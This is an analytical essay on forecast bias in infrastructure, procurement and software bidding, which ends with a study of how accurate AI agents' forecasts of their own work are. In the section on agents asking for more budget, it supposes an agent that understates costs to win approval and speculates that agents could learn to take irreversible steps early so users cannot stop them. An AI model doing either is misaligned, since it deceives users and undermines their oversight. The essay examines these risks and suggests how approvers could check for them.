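- Deliberate understatement explains both the direction of the errors and the lack of improvement. Low estimates help a project get approved, and forecasters rarely suffer for them.

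The Channel Tunnel is one example. In 1987 its owner, Eurotunnel, told investors that 10 percent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80 percent over budget. The estimate assumed that there would be no delays, no new safety requirements and no trouble with geology or contractors. The World Bank found this kind of assumption so common that it named it the "EGAP-principle", for "everything goes according to plan".

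Promoters may also leave out environmental and safety measures at first, even though these will add to the project's cost later. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this "salami tactics", because the costs appear one slice at a time.

The selection effect weakens the argument by elimination. Honest errors that average zero over all proposals do not average zero among approved projects, and experience does not change this. The estimator has no bias to unlearn, so approved projects will keep overrunning for as long as estimates remain equally noisy.

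The argument against optimism as the explanation also assumes that forecasters get useful feedback, but a railway may open ten years after the forecast, when the forecasters have moved on. If 70 years is long enough for forecasters to learn, it should also be long enough for approvers to stop believing them. Perhaps many approvers did not mind, because they wanted the projects too. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledged that they had not provided final proof of lying, and called for interviews with forecasters on many projects.

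### What planners told interviewers

Flyvbjerg describes two sets of interviews that provide more direct evidence. In the 1980s the planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on public transport in the United States. One young planner had estimated that a streetcar extension would carry two to three thousand passengers a day. An elected county supervisor told her to redo the calculation and get twelve to fifteen thousand, which he thought the project needed to win a federal grant. When she refused, he asked her boss to give the job to someone else.

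Another planner admitted to repeatedly lowering the cost estimates and raising the passenger forecasts for a local politician who was competing for federal money. After the project opened with higher costs and fewer passengers than forecast, the politician told the press he had relied on his staff's numbers.

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI conducted similar interviews in Britain in 2004. A local transport planner said that planners often know the real costs but find it hard to pass them on, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Another interviewee described project approval as "passing the test". A project manager said that most decent consultants would write off obviously bad projects, but many had an incentive to keep doubtful ones going.

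These interviews show that some forecasters knowingly submit false numbers, which data on overruns alone can't show. The interviews don't show how common this is. Wachs called the abuse "nearly universal", but he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

The interviews are also poor evidence against optimism bias. Flyvbjerg notes that forecasters don't name optimism as a main cause of their errors, but concedes that they might be unaware of it. He still concludes that the interviews refute unintentional error as the explanation where political pressure is high. This goes too far, because people can report only the distortions they know about.

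### Scope changes and the choice of baseline

Construction management researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui made the sharpest attack on this work in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018). They reject the choice between error and lies as a false dichotomy. According to TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, they divide the field into "psycho-strategists" such as Flyvbjerg, who blame delusion and deception, and "evolutionists", who blame changes in a project's scope and definition between inception and completion.

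Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also object to measuring overruns from the budget at the decision to build. They prefer the budget at contract signing, which comes later and usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the right baseline depends on the question. Measuring from the contract budget shows how well a contractor kept to its price, whereas measuring from the budget at the decision to build shows whether the people who approved the project were well informed. The second question is the one that matters for plan approval, so Flyvbjerg's baseline is better here.

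The dispute over scope changes is harder to settle. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that scope changes, geology and bad weather raise costs, but deny that these are root causes. Nobody can predict which problem a particular tunnel will hit, but past tunnels show how often *some* expensive problem occurs, and an estimate should allow for it.

This answers the objection for problems that a forecaster should expect, but some projects grow because the client decides it wants something else. *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns* (Andalib and Mills, 2026) describes a study of twelve Norwegian projects with exceptionally large overruns. The increase averaged about 350 percent before construction began and about 45 percent during construction. One project began as an upgrade of an old ski jump and became two new hills and a large arena. The original estimate may have been good for the original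 plan. By contrast, the first estimate for the Oslo Opera House left out the redesign of the surrounding roads, which later became a separate project and cost more than the opera house. Both cases would count as scope changes, but only the opera house estimate misled the approver about what the plan required.

The 2018 reply also says that delusion and deception are complementary explanations, and that one project can suffer from both. This is a softer position than in 2002, when Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl rejected optimism as a primary cause. The two sides now seem closer on the facts than their language suggests, and part of their remaining disagreement is about what to call a root cause.

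Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui have less support for doubting that overruns are common. A study Love co-authored found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian projects, even though it measured them from the contract. They cite the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found overruns in only 34 percent of 542 projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that the institute removed 56 projects with very large overruns and assumed no early overrun wherever early cost data were missing. Among 51 projects that the institute researched by hand, 65 percent overran, and the average overrun was 52 percent.

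Counting studies on each side would not resolve the dispute. Andalib and Mills reviewed 108 papers on overruns and found that 66 relied on questionnaires or interviews that recorded people's perceptions, mostly by asking them to rate how important different causes were. A project manager who is asked why a project overran has a reason to mention scope changes before bad estimates.

### Overruns without any deception

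Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, raised a different objection to the reasoning. They proved that the selection effect produces overruns even when approval depends only loosely on the forecasts, as long as projects with better forecasts are somewhat more likely to go ahead.

To see how large the effect could be, they took the 461 road and rail projects that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors to create imperfect forecasts, and selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the selected projects cost on average about 15 percent more than forecast. With a standard deviation of 50 percent, the average overrun was about 30 percent.

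Tougher competition made the overruns larger. When the researchers duplicated the list to get 4,610 candidates and selected a tenth of them, errors with a standard deviation of 40 percent led to an average overrun of almost 40 percent. In a survey of 21 studies of real projects, average overruns were between 0 and 50 percent.

The simulation shows only that selection could account for overruns of the usual size, because the researchers chose the size of the errors and assumed that planners rank projects by the ratio of benefits to costs. Some studies of real decisions find that this ratio has little or no influence. The researchers also compared only average overruns, and did not test whether selection would produce overruns in 86 percent of projects. They write that they refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but "cannot refute his conclusion". The 2018 reply to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui still claims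 that honest errors would be close to random.

Selection has a larger effect when estimates are noisier, so if it were equally strict for every type of project, average overruns should be roughly proportional to their spread. Bridges and tunnels have by far the largest spread, yet rail has the largest average overrun. The average overrun is 1.16 standard deviations for rail, 0.68 for roads and 0.54 for bridges and tunnels. Either rail projects face stricter selection or something else is lowering their estimates.

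Rail projects may well face stricter selection. American cities compete for limited federal transit grants, whereas states receive most federal highway money by formula. But competition also makes a low estimate more valuable, so cities have more reason to lie. The gap between rail and roads therefore fits both explanations.

### Swedish costs before and after the final decision

Most studies cover only finished projects. Eliasson followed Swedish projects from their first appearance in a national plan, which shows when costs rise. The government must approve a project when it enters the plan, when it moves to late planning, and again when it is ready for construction.

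Estimated costs rose by almost 60 percent on average between a project's first appearance in the plan and the point where construction could start. They rose very little after that. For 276 projects completed between 2004 and 2022, the final cost exceeded the estimate at the last decision by 1 percent at the median and 4 percent on average, and the average was the same for roads and railways.

Andalib and Mills credit the three decision points with making the final estimates accurate. Eliasson argues instead that the government rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, even if its cost has soared, so the first decision, made when the least is known, matters most. By the final decision, almost no selection remains and a promoter has little to gain from a low estimate. Both selection and lowballing would therefore predict accurate estimates at that stage, as would better information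 about the design.

Other Swedish agencies report the same pattern. Trafa (2025), the government's transport analysis agency, finds that the largest cost increases generally occur in early planning. The Swedish NAO's *Large and systematic cost increases in government infrastructure investments* (2021) finds that neither the government nor the Transport Administration, which plans the projects, communicates the increases that arise along the way. Without that information, parliament would struggle to learn how far to trust early estimates.

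Early commitment also raises costs for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Eliasson describes how landowners and municipalities can demand expensive additions to a project because they know the government won't cancel it. Project managers also have little reason to look for savings as long as they stay within budget.

Eliasson doubts that the Transport Administration has much reason to understate costs, because its budget depends on total infrastructure funding, not on the estimates for individual projects. Outside promoters have more to gain. He thinks they sometimes misrepresent costs, but that nobody knows how much this contributes.

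His data also suggest an explanation that requires neither bias nor selection. Half of the projects had cost increases of 20 percent or less before construction, and a minority with enormous increases pulled up the average. Early estimates seem to be close to the most likely cost, which is lower than the average cost when a few projects go badly wrong. In the database migration from the earlier sections, the most likely cost is 6,000 dollars, but the risk of an outage raises the average to 11,000. A forecaster who reports 6,000 is right about the most likely cost, but if the approver takes the figure for an average, it understates the cost by almost half.

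### Data that would separate the explanations

Overruns alone are not enough to distinguish selection, optimism and deception. Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest a test that needs data only on approved projects. If selection causes overruns, and forecast errors simply add to or subtract from a project's true value, forecasts should be most inflated for the projects that turn out worst. But deception would produce the same pattern, since the promoter of a bad project has to exaggerate more to get it approved.

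Outcomes for rejected projects would be much more useful, but Eliasson and Fosgerau had none. Independent estimates could partly substitute for them. Suppose outside engineers re-estimated the cost of every candidate before anyone chose among them. If selection were the only problem, their estimates would match the promoters' on average, so lower estimates from the promoters across the whole list would suggest optimism or lowballing. This comparison would work only if the engineers were free of optimism themselves. Some selection would also have happened already, because promoters drop projects that look expensive before they reach any official list.

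Distinguishing optimism from deception requires evidence of what forecasters believed. The best evidence would be an organisation's first internal estimate alongside the one it submitted. Wachs's interviewees described revisions between the first estimate and the submitted one, but the two interview studies are too small to show how often this happens.

Researchers could also compare projects that face equal competition but differ in who pays. A city that has to cover its own overruns should understate costs less than one spending national money, while selection would affect both equally. The Norwegian study of twelve projects gives limited support for this. It found that recipients often understated costs or overstated benefits when someone else was paying, but it covered only projects with extreme overruns.

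Eliasson argues that the cause of cost overruns matters less than people think, because the remedy is to cancel projects whose costs rise too far, whatever the reason. This is right about cancellation, but the cause matters much more to an approver who wants to correct forecasts in advance, because a correction for luck does not work against lowballing.

### Predictions of environmental damage

Many countries require an *environmental impact assessment* before they approve a mine, dam or factory. The developer, usually through consultants it pays, predicts the project's side effects, and an authority decides whether they are acceptable. The developer has an incentive to understate the damage, much as a railway promoter has an incentive to understate the cost.

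Ralf Buckley tested such predictions in *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia* (1991). The audit covered predictions that were specific enough to test and had monitoring data. On Buckley's scale, a perfect prediction scores 100 percent, and one wrong by a factor of two scores 50 percent. The average score was 44 percent, with a standard error of 5.

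Predictions scored 33 percent on average where the impact was worse than expected, and 53 percent where it was as expected or milder. The overall average of 44 percent implies that impacts were worse than predicted in roughly 45 percent of cases. So the predictions were very inaccurate but, unlike rail estimates, not heavily biased in the developer's favour. The lower score for worse-than-expected impacts could be partly chance, since the difference between the two groups is slightly less than two standard errors. It could also reflect developers' incentives, or the fact that environmental damage can exceed a prediction many times over but cannot fall below zero.

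Most predictions are never tested this way. In an earlier British audit, *Post-Development Audits to Investigate the Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions* (1984), Ronald Bisset examined close to 800 predictions for four large developments and could check only about a tenth of them. The rest were too vague, or nobody had collected the right data. Roughly three quarters of the predictions he could check were probably accurate.

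The predictions that get audited are the ones that someone was willing to put a number on, which probably makes environmental predictions look more honest than they are. A developer that expects serious damage to a river can write that effects on water quality will be "minor", and no auditor can prove the statement wrong. An approver who wants to learn from past side effects therefore has to require measurable predictions before the project starts and monitoring afterwards.

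### Forecasts from people who want a rejection

Companies often oppose new environmental or safety rules, and they supply much of the information about what compliance will cost. If incentives determine the direction of errors, forecasts of these costs should be too high.

Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecast and actual costs for more than two dozen regulations, most of them American, in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000). The forecasts of total cost were too high for about half of the rules and too low for only a few, which at first seems to be the opposite of the pattern for railways.

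It is less clear on closer inspection. The forecasts came from the regulatory agencies, which wanted their rules adopted, even if the agencies drew on figures from industry. For rules from the two main agencies in the study, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the forecast cost *per unit* of improvement was too high about as often as too low. Total costs were lower than forecast largely because the rules achieved less than the agencies had expected. Some companies did not comply, and some agencies had misjudged how much pollution there was to remove.

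Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 100 tons of a pollutant at $1,000 a ton, or $100,000 in total. If companies remove only 60 tons at the same price, the total is $60,000. The agency has overestimated both the cost and the benefit by the same proportion. We would expect an agency that wants its rule approved to overstate the benefit.

Forecasts of unit costs were consistently too high for one group of rules, those that used economic incentives such as tradable pollution permits. The study's main explanation is innovation. Companies that can choose how to cut pollution, and save money by doing it cheaply, find methods that forecasters hadn't considered. This would make forecasts too high even if every company had answered honestly.

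Selection does not explain the results for total costs either. If rules with high cost forecasts are less likely to be adopted, those that are adopted should cost *more* than forecast, as railways do. Something else outweighed this effect, but these data can't show how much of it was industry exaggeration.

### Whether errors follow the incentive

| Forecast | What its supplier wants | Result |
|---|---|---|
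| Rail construction cost | Approval | 45% above forecast on average |
| Road construction cost | Approval | 20% above forecast on average |
| Rail passengers | Approval | 51% below forecast on average |
| Road traffic | Approval | 9.5% above forecast on average |
| Swedish construction cost at the final decision | Approval, but cancellation is rare | 4% above forecast on average |
| Environmental impacts in Australia | Approval | Worse than predicted in a little under half of cases |
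| Total cost of regulations | Approval (agencies) or rejection (industry) | More often below forecast than above |

Rail forecasts fit the incentive most clearly, because they tend to understate costs and overstate passenger numbers, and both errors favour the promoter. Road traffic forecasts are the clearest exception. Across 183 roads, traffic was on average 9.5 percent higher than forecast, even though promoters gain from high forecasts and selection should also favour roads whose traffic was overestimated. Flyvbjerg treats these forecasts as unbiased, but with a standard deviation of 44 percent, the average is almost three standard errors above zero. An ordinary modelling error, perhaps missing the extra trips that people make once a new road opens, seems to have outweighed both the incentive and the selection effect.

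An approver therefore can't work out the size of an error, or even reliably its direction, from the proposer's interests alone. The same promoter may understate both the cost of a road and its traffic. The accuracy of past forecasts of the same kind is a much better guide. For AI agents, that means measuring the accuracy of their cost, success and side-effect forecasts separately.

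## Low bids and later renegotiation in procurement

Contractors can understate their bids, although this should be harder than understating a planner's estimate because a contractor promises to do the work for the price it bids. Many contracts allow that price to change after work has begun. A contractor can therefore bid less than the job will cost, win, and wait until it has become expensive to replace. It can then recover the difference by renegotiating the price or through *change orders*, which add or alter work and adjust the payment. The buyer could choose among several firms before the award, but by this point it depends on one. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

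### How a bid below cost can make a profit

Suppose a company hires a contractor to migrate its database, with no risk of an outage. The work would cost any competent contractor 6,000 dollars. One firm bids 6,500. Another bids 5,000, which is 1,000 below its cost, and wins. The company pays half the price at the halfway point and the rest at the end.

Halfway through, the contractor has spent 3,000 dollars and received 2,500. Finishing will cost it another 3,000, for which the contract pays 2,500, so it would save 500 dollars by walking away. The company would then need a new firm to take over a half-moved database, and that firm would charge 5,500. Any new price between 3,000 and 5,500 dollars for the second half is better for both sides than a break-up. If they settle in the middle, at 4,250, the contractor receives:

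2,500 + 4,250 = 6,750 dollars

The contractor makes a profit of 750 dollars, and the company pays more than the honest bid it turned down.

The low bid pays only because the contractor is hard to replace. If another firm would finish the job for 3,200 dollars, the two sides would settle at 3,100 and the contractor would lose 400 overall. The contractor breaks even when a replacement would charge 4,000. An enforceable penalty of more than 500 dollars for walking away would also make the threat to quit unbelievable, because finishing at the original price would then cost the contractor less than quitting.

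If all bidders expect to renegotiate, competition would push the winning bid down to 3,500 dollars, since 1,750 for the first half and a renegotiated 4,250 for the second exactly cover the cost. The company would no longer overpay for the work, but it would approve the project on a bid 2,500 dollars below the actual cost. If the migration were worth 5,600 dollars to the company, it would accept the bid and end up paying 6,000. It would still be right to continue at the halfway point, because it would then pay another 4,250 dollars for a migration worth 5,600.

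### Turin's switch to the lowest bid

The best evidence linking low prices to later overruns comes from Italy. Until 2003, the city of Turin awarded most roadworks through an auction in which a formula excluded bids far below the average, and the lowest remaining bid won. In January 2003, after collusion among bidders became public, the city began giving contracts to the lowest bidder unless city engineers judged the bid unreliable. The county of Turin followed two months later. The central government challenged both reforms in court, which kept other authorities from copying them until 2006.

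Decarolis (2014), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening*, used this accident of timing. The study compares how results changed in Turin with how they changed at similar authorities in northern Italy that had to keep the old system. In the 2013 manuscript, Decarolis reports these effects for simple public works, mostly road repairs:

| Effect of the switch | City of Turin | County of Turin |
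|---|---|---|
| Discount offered by the winner | up 12–14% of the ceiling price | up about 8% |
| Cost overrun | up 4–7% of the ceiling price | about a third of the city's increase, not statistically significant |
| Delay | up 19–39% of the contract time | about a third of the city's increase, not statistically significant |
| Time taken to check bids and award the contract | up 24–34 days | up 35–59 days |

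On a job with a ceiling price of one million euros, the city's winning bid fell by about 130,000 euros and the later overrun grew by about 60,000. By these estimates, renegotiation offset between a third and a half of the initial saving, though the figure in the abstract is half or more. Contractors evidently got extra payments even though Italian rules allowed them only in exceptional cases, such as errors in the original design.

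The city still saved perhaps 70,000 euros on that job, before counting the cost of delays. However, the old auctions were a poor comparison because firms had been rigging them, and some of the saving probably came from breaking up cartels.

The county saved less than the city at first, but it also lost less of that saving to overruns. If its overruns rose by 2 percent of the ceiling price, its net saving was about 6 percent, compared with 7 percent for the city. So the two seem to have paid about the same in the end, but the county's winning bids were a better guide to the final cost. This may be because the county spent longer checking bids. But it also depended on money from the central government and had less room to pay for overruns, so contractors may have expected to gain less from renegotiating. With only two authorities, the study can't separate these explanations.

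### Concessions in Latin America

A *concession* gives a private company the right to build or run a road, port or water system, usually for decades, and to earn money from its users. A bidder can win by promising low tolls or high investment, then ask for better terms once the government depends on it to provide the service.

Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, examined nearly 1,000 Latin American concessions awarded between the mid-1980s and 2000. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2014) report in *Renegotiations* that 54.4 percent of the transport concessions and 74.4 percent of the water and sanitation concessions were later renegotiated. In a set of 307 concessions from the region, the parties renegotiated 162, on average three and a half years after signing.

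That is early in a contract meant to last for decades, and it suggests that many of the original terms were never realistic, but it doesn't show who was responsible. Governments also ask for renegotiation. In Chile, some renegotiations added new investments to existing concessions, which points to poor preparation and to governments spending outside their normal budgets. A currency crisis can also make honest terms unworkable. The Latin American figures therefore measure how often winning terms fail to last, but are much weaker evidence of deliberate underbidding than the Turin study.

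### Buy-in in defence contracts

Defence officials call deliberate underbidding *buy-in*. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing, defines it as bidding below expected cost while hoping to recover the loss, either by raising the price after the award (for example, through unnecessary or overpriced change orders) or by winning follow-on contracts at inflated prices.

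Follow-on contracts matter a great deal in defence because the government can rarely buy more of an aircraft from anyone but the company that developed it, which owns the tooling and employs the engineers who understand the design. That company can lose money on development and still profit from production, spare parts and upgrades. It may therefore never need to renegotiate the original contract, and comparing that contract's price with its final cost would show no overrun.

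The air force or navy may also welcome the low bid, because it wants the aircraft and needs the legislature to pay for them. It approves the contractor's bid but proposes the whole programme to the legislature, so it and the contractor both have a reason to prefer a low figure.

A supplier that bids low is gambling that the buyer will later pay more. In the 1960s, the US Air Force's contract with Lockheed for the C-5A transport plane included a formula that raised the price of a second batch if the first went over budget. The formula was meant to protect Lockheed from honest mistakes, but it also weakened the penalty for a low bid. Costs rose steeply, and the Air Force bought fewer planes than planned. By contrast, Boeing's contract for the KC-46 tanker, won in 2011, limited what the government would pay for development. The Air Force mostly held to the price, and Boeing has recorded losses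 of more than 7 billion dollars on the programme.

### Changes that come from incomplete designs

A low bid followed by many changes can also have an innocent explanation. In most construction contracts, the buyer's engineers draw up the design and the contractor prices it. If the drawings leave out a drainage pipe, somebody has to pay for it later, even if the bid was honest.

On Boston's "Big Dig", a road and tunnel project, 12,000 changes to more than 150 contracts added $1.6 billion to the cost. The working version of *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2007) cites the *Boston Globe*'s finding that about $1.1 billion of this came from deficient designs. Incomplete drawings accounted for $737 million, and ground or site conditions that differed from the drawings accounted for $357 million. The parties still disputed who was to blame.

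But contractors can take advantage of a flawed design if they spot the flaw before bidding. California's transport department, Caltrans, lists the quantities it expects to need, and contractors bid a price per unit. The lowest total at the *estimated* quantities wins, while Caltrans pays for the *actual* quantities. Bajari and colleagues give an example with three items:

| Item | Estimated quantity | Plain bid per unit | Skewed bid per unit | Quantity the contractor expects |
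|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt (tons) | 25,000 | $25.00 | $26.60 | 30,000 |
| Sidewalk (square yards) | 10,000 | $9.00 | $5.00 | 7,000 |
| Rumble strips | 50 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 50 |

Both bids total 715,250 dollars at the estimated quantities, so they are equally likely to win. At the quantities the contractor expects, the plain bid would bring in 813,250 dollars and the skewed one 833,250. The contractor gains the extra 20,000 dollars by knowing that Caltrans has miscounted and not telling it.

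In practice, California's paving contractors charged only slightly higher unit prices for items that overran. Across 414 contracts from 1999 and 2000, an item that overran by 10 percent had a unit price about a quarter of one percent higher. Caltrans can reject a lopsided bid and can renegotiate the price of any item that overruns by more than 25 percent.

Bids on the same contracts were higher when changes raised the price more. If contractors were bidding low and recovering the money through changes, their bids should have fallen by a dollar for every dollar of profit they expected from changes. In Collin's replication, *Adaption Costs in Public Procurement Auctions*, which uses data from 1999 to 2005, each dollar of upward price adjustment went with a bid about 80 cents higher. Bajari and colleagues explain this by the cost of the changes themselves, because crews stand idle while engineers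 redraw the plans and both sides spend money on disputes. The published version, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), estimates these *adaptation costs* at 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid, well above the profit that contractors earn from facing weak competition. Contractors include these costs in their bids, which raises the price the public pays.

Terrain could explain why high bids and many changes go together, because mountain roads are both expensive and likely to need changes. Caltrans's own cost estimate explains almost 99 percent of the variation in bids, but most of that variation is the difference between small and large projects. The unexplained remainder still allows typical errors of around $800,000 on contracts averaging $3.2 million. A better check uses the fact that some Caltrans engineers allow more changes than others, regardless of terrain. It gave similar but less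 precise results.

Underbidding therefore seems unprofitable in California. On average, the final payment exceeded the winning bid by only 5 to 6 percent of Caltrans's estimate. Caltrans is an experienced buyer with good price records, and the work is routine paving, which many firms can do.

However, incomplete designs can't explain why overruns in Turin rose when the city began choosing the lowest bid, because a missing drainage pipe costs the same whichever type of auction the city uses. Either the new winners planned to renegotiate or they had honestly underestimated the work.

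### Software bids and honest underestimates

Honest underestimates can be very large when costs are uncertain, as in software development. Jørgensen and Grimstad (2005), in *Over-Optimism in Software Development Projects*, analysed the *winner's curse*, the form that the optimizer's curse takes in auctions, where the lowest bidder is often the one that has underestimated the job most. They illustrated it with a real bidding round and simulated the effects of more bidders and greater uncertainty. In several realistic scenarios where firms were somewhat optimistic on average and each expected a 25 percent profit, the winner made a substantial loss with only five bidders.

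Shrinking the winning bid toward the average, as with the migration forecasts earlier, gives the size of the effect. Suppose bids average 10,000 dollars and the client accepts one of 5,000. In an example that Jørgensen gives in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, the correlation between estimated and actual effort is 0.6, and estimates vary twice as much as actual effort. Only 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent, of the winner's distance from the average is then real, so its expected cost is:

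10,000 − 0.3 × (10,000 − 5,000) = 8,500 dollars

The winner overruns its bid by 70 percent, although the bidders as a group have no bias at all.

Much of this work draws on a field study, *An empirical study of software project bidding* (Jørgensen and Carelius, 2004), in which 35 companies bid for the same contract. The researchers then paid four of them to build the software. According to Jørgensen's *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates*, the three companies chosen wholly or partly on price overran by 130 to 174 percent, while the one chosen mainly for competence overran by 15 percent. Companies with relevant experience had bid about 60 percent more than those without it, which suggests that many low bidders didn't understand the job.

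Four companies are too few to establish much, and a company with a small overrun can still charge a high price. The competent company charged more than seven times as much as the cheapest. Even if the cheapest had overrun by 174 percent and billed for all of it, the client would have paid less than half the competent company's price. With the cheap bid, however, the client got lower quality and had to put more of its own effort into supporting and monitoring the work.

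The experiment in Jørgensen (2013), *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, shows more clearly that overruns can occur without bad faith. Twenty software developers estimated five tasks and then carried them out. The lower an estimate was, the more likely it was to overrun, so a client who picked the lowest estimates would have seen large overruns.

Fixed prices give software clients only limited protection, because nobody can fully specify how well a program should work and a company that is losing money can deliver something worse. In an online marketplace for small software jobs, Jørgensen found that choosing a bid 25 percent below the average was associated with 9 percent more failed projects, among providers with similar records. The median price was only 50 dollars before the smallest jobs were excluded, and clients who choose cheap bids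 may also manage projects badly. Still, a proposer who can't get more money may save on quality instead, and comparing the forecast with the final price would not reveal this.

### An agent that asks for more budget halfway

Suppose a finished task is worth 100 dollars to a user, and an AI agent will need 120 dollars of computing to complete it. The user would reject an honest forecast. The agent forecasts 60 dollars, spends it, and asks for another 60. The user agrees, because the result is worth more than the additional 60 dollars, but loses 20 dollars overall.

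This part of the contractor's strategy applies fully to agents. It works even if the agent is easy to replace, because the user would also approve another agent that could finish for 60 dollars. The user can do better by treating the request as evidence of how accurate the agent's forecasts are. If the second forecast is as far off as the first, finishing will cost 120 dollars, and the user should stop.

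The contractor's bargaining power applies less to AI agents. A contractor can threaten to leave, and it keeps whatever it can charge above its costs. An agent doesn't keep any such profit, although a company that charges for its agent by usage earns more from a longer task. The user also usually has the files and logs, so another agent can take over without the large premium that a new contractor would charge. But a new copy of the same model will probably make the same forecasting errors, so switching to one may not produce a better estimate.

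The user loses little by stopping the agent if it has been working on a separate copy of the code, which the user can throw away. The loss is much larger if the agent has moved half of a live database and customers' orders are now split between the old system and the new one. If repairing that would cost 80 dollars, a user who values the finished task at 100 dollars should be willing to pay up to 180 dollars to have it finished. A spending cap limits the bill but leaves the user with the half-moved database.

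A contractor can blame an incomplete design on Caltrans's engineers, who write the list of quantities, whereas an agent usually writes its own plan. The agent is therefore responsible for leaving out a step it could have foreseen. But users often give vague instructions and change their minds, and some problems only appear once work has begun. An approver who treats every request for more budget as a sign of lowballing would encourage the agent to pad its first forecast, or to stay within budget by skipping tests.

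Unlike most contractors, an agent often chooses the order of its own steps, so it also controls how soon stopping would cause damage. When migrating a database, for example, it could test the move on a copy first or start with the live records. If training rewards agents for finished tasks, and users are more likely to grant extra budget when stopping would cause damage, an agent could learn to take irreversible steps early. The procurement studies don't test this, but an approver can check the plan for early irreversible steps before work starts.

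## How accurate AI agents' forecasts of their own work are

A contractor that deliberately bids below cost knows roughly what the job will cost, but it is much less clear that AI agents can predict what their own work will require. In experiments, they overestimate their chance of success and underestimate how much computing they will use, but the leading models usually overestimate how long they will take. These agents had nothing to gain from getting a plan approved, so the results show how inaccurate their forecasts are without an incentive to lowball.

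### Chance of success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models forecast their success on 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks that usually require changes to several files. One copy of a model worked on each problem, and other copies of the same model estimated the chance that it would succeed. Some did so beforehand, when they could read the code but not run it. Others looked at the work when it was a quarter, half or three quarters done, or reviewed the finished solution. The average forecasts were:

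| Model | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | Finished | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The paper's best-known result, a predicted success rate of 77 percent against an actual rate of 22 percent, comes from Gemini's reviews of finished work. Gemini's forecasts before the work began were even less accurate.

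Higher forecasts barely went with better odds of success, so an approver would have little basis for correcting the agents' overconfidence. When a problem the agent solved was paired with one it failed, GPT-5.2-Codex had given the solved problem the higher forecast before starting work 62 percent of the time, Claude 64 percent and Gemini 53 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. With only 100 problems, even the results for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude are hard to distinguish from guessing.

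GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts before it began work had a Brier score, the squared-error penalty described earlier, of 0.33, where lower is better. Forecasting 35 percent every time, the share of such problems it solves, would have scored 0.23. The other two models' forecasts also scored worse than a constant forecast of their own success rates. An approver with a record of the agent's past results on similar tasks would therefore have done better to rely on that record and ignore the agent's forecasts.

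Seeing the finished solution did not help the models predict whether it would succeed. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. The copy that forecast beforehand gave the agent a 45 percent chance of success, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. The copy that reviewed the finished code found it sensible and gave it an 82 percent chance, but the code failed. Across all three models, copies that reviewed finished work were slightly worse at telling successes from failures than copies that had never seen a solution, although the differences could be due to chance.

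The agents' confidence fell during the work by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a falling forecast did not indicate that a particular run was likely to fail. Claude became too pessimistic, forecasting a 17 percent chance of success at the last checkpoint.

### Newer models on longer engineering tasks

Those three models are now about a year old. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen newer ones, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, such as designing an electric aircraft. Agents were given sample cases to work with, but their final score came from hidden cases. Scores run from 0 for the solution they started with to 100 for an estimate of the best attainable result.

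After each run on 21 of the tasks, the model that had done the work read the log and forecast the hidden score. All fourteen models were too optimistic, by 21 points on average. Average errors for individual models ranged from 13 points to 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon). The models also gave a range that should have contained the score 80 percent of the time. The score fell within that range in 55 percent of runs, below it in 44 percent, and very rarely above it.

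The agents' forecasts relied too much on the sample cases. Their solutions scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the samples, but the agents expected a drop of only 5.5 points. On two tasks, the solution had to work on machines or regions that the samples did not cover. The agents forecast scores of 75 to 82 on those tasks, but their solutions scored 24 to 33.

In about half the runs, the agent noted that its work might not generalise, but its forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as the rest. An approver should therefore not assume that a plan's forecasts account for the risks it lists.

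The forecasts were better at ranking attempts. Using the model's own forecasts to choose among eight attempts at a task would have captured 41 percent of the improvement that a perfect choice offers over a random one. But the models made these forecasts after doing the work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that small models' confidence at the first step was no better than chance at telling successful attempts at a task from failed ones, although it did separate easy tasks from hard ones. *Last Step Matters* (2026), which covers models with up to a trillion parameters, also concludes that early uncertainty can't predict failure in long tasks.

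Both benchmarks probably make agents look more overconfident than they are on everyday work. An agent that forecast a 70 percent chance of success on every task would be well calibrated if it succeeded 70 percent of the time, but would look badly overconfident on harder tasks where it succeeded a third of the time. SWE-bench Pro is hard, and Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which leading agents already did well. They kept 26 of the roughly 400 candidate tasks that passed their automated checks. This is the same selection effect as before, but here it favours tasks where agents do worse than expected.

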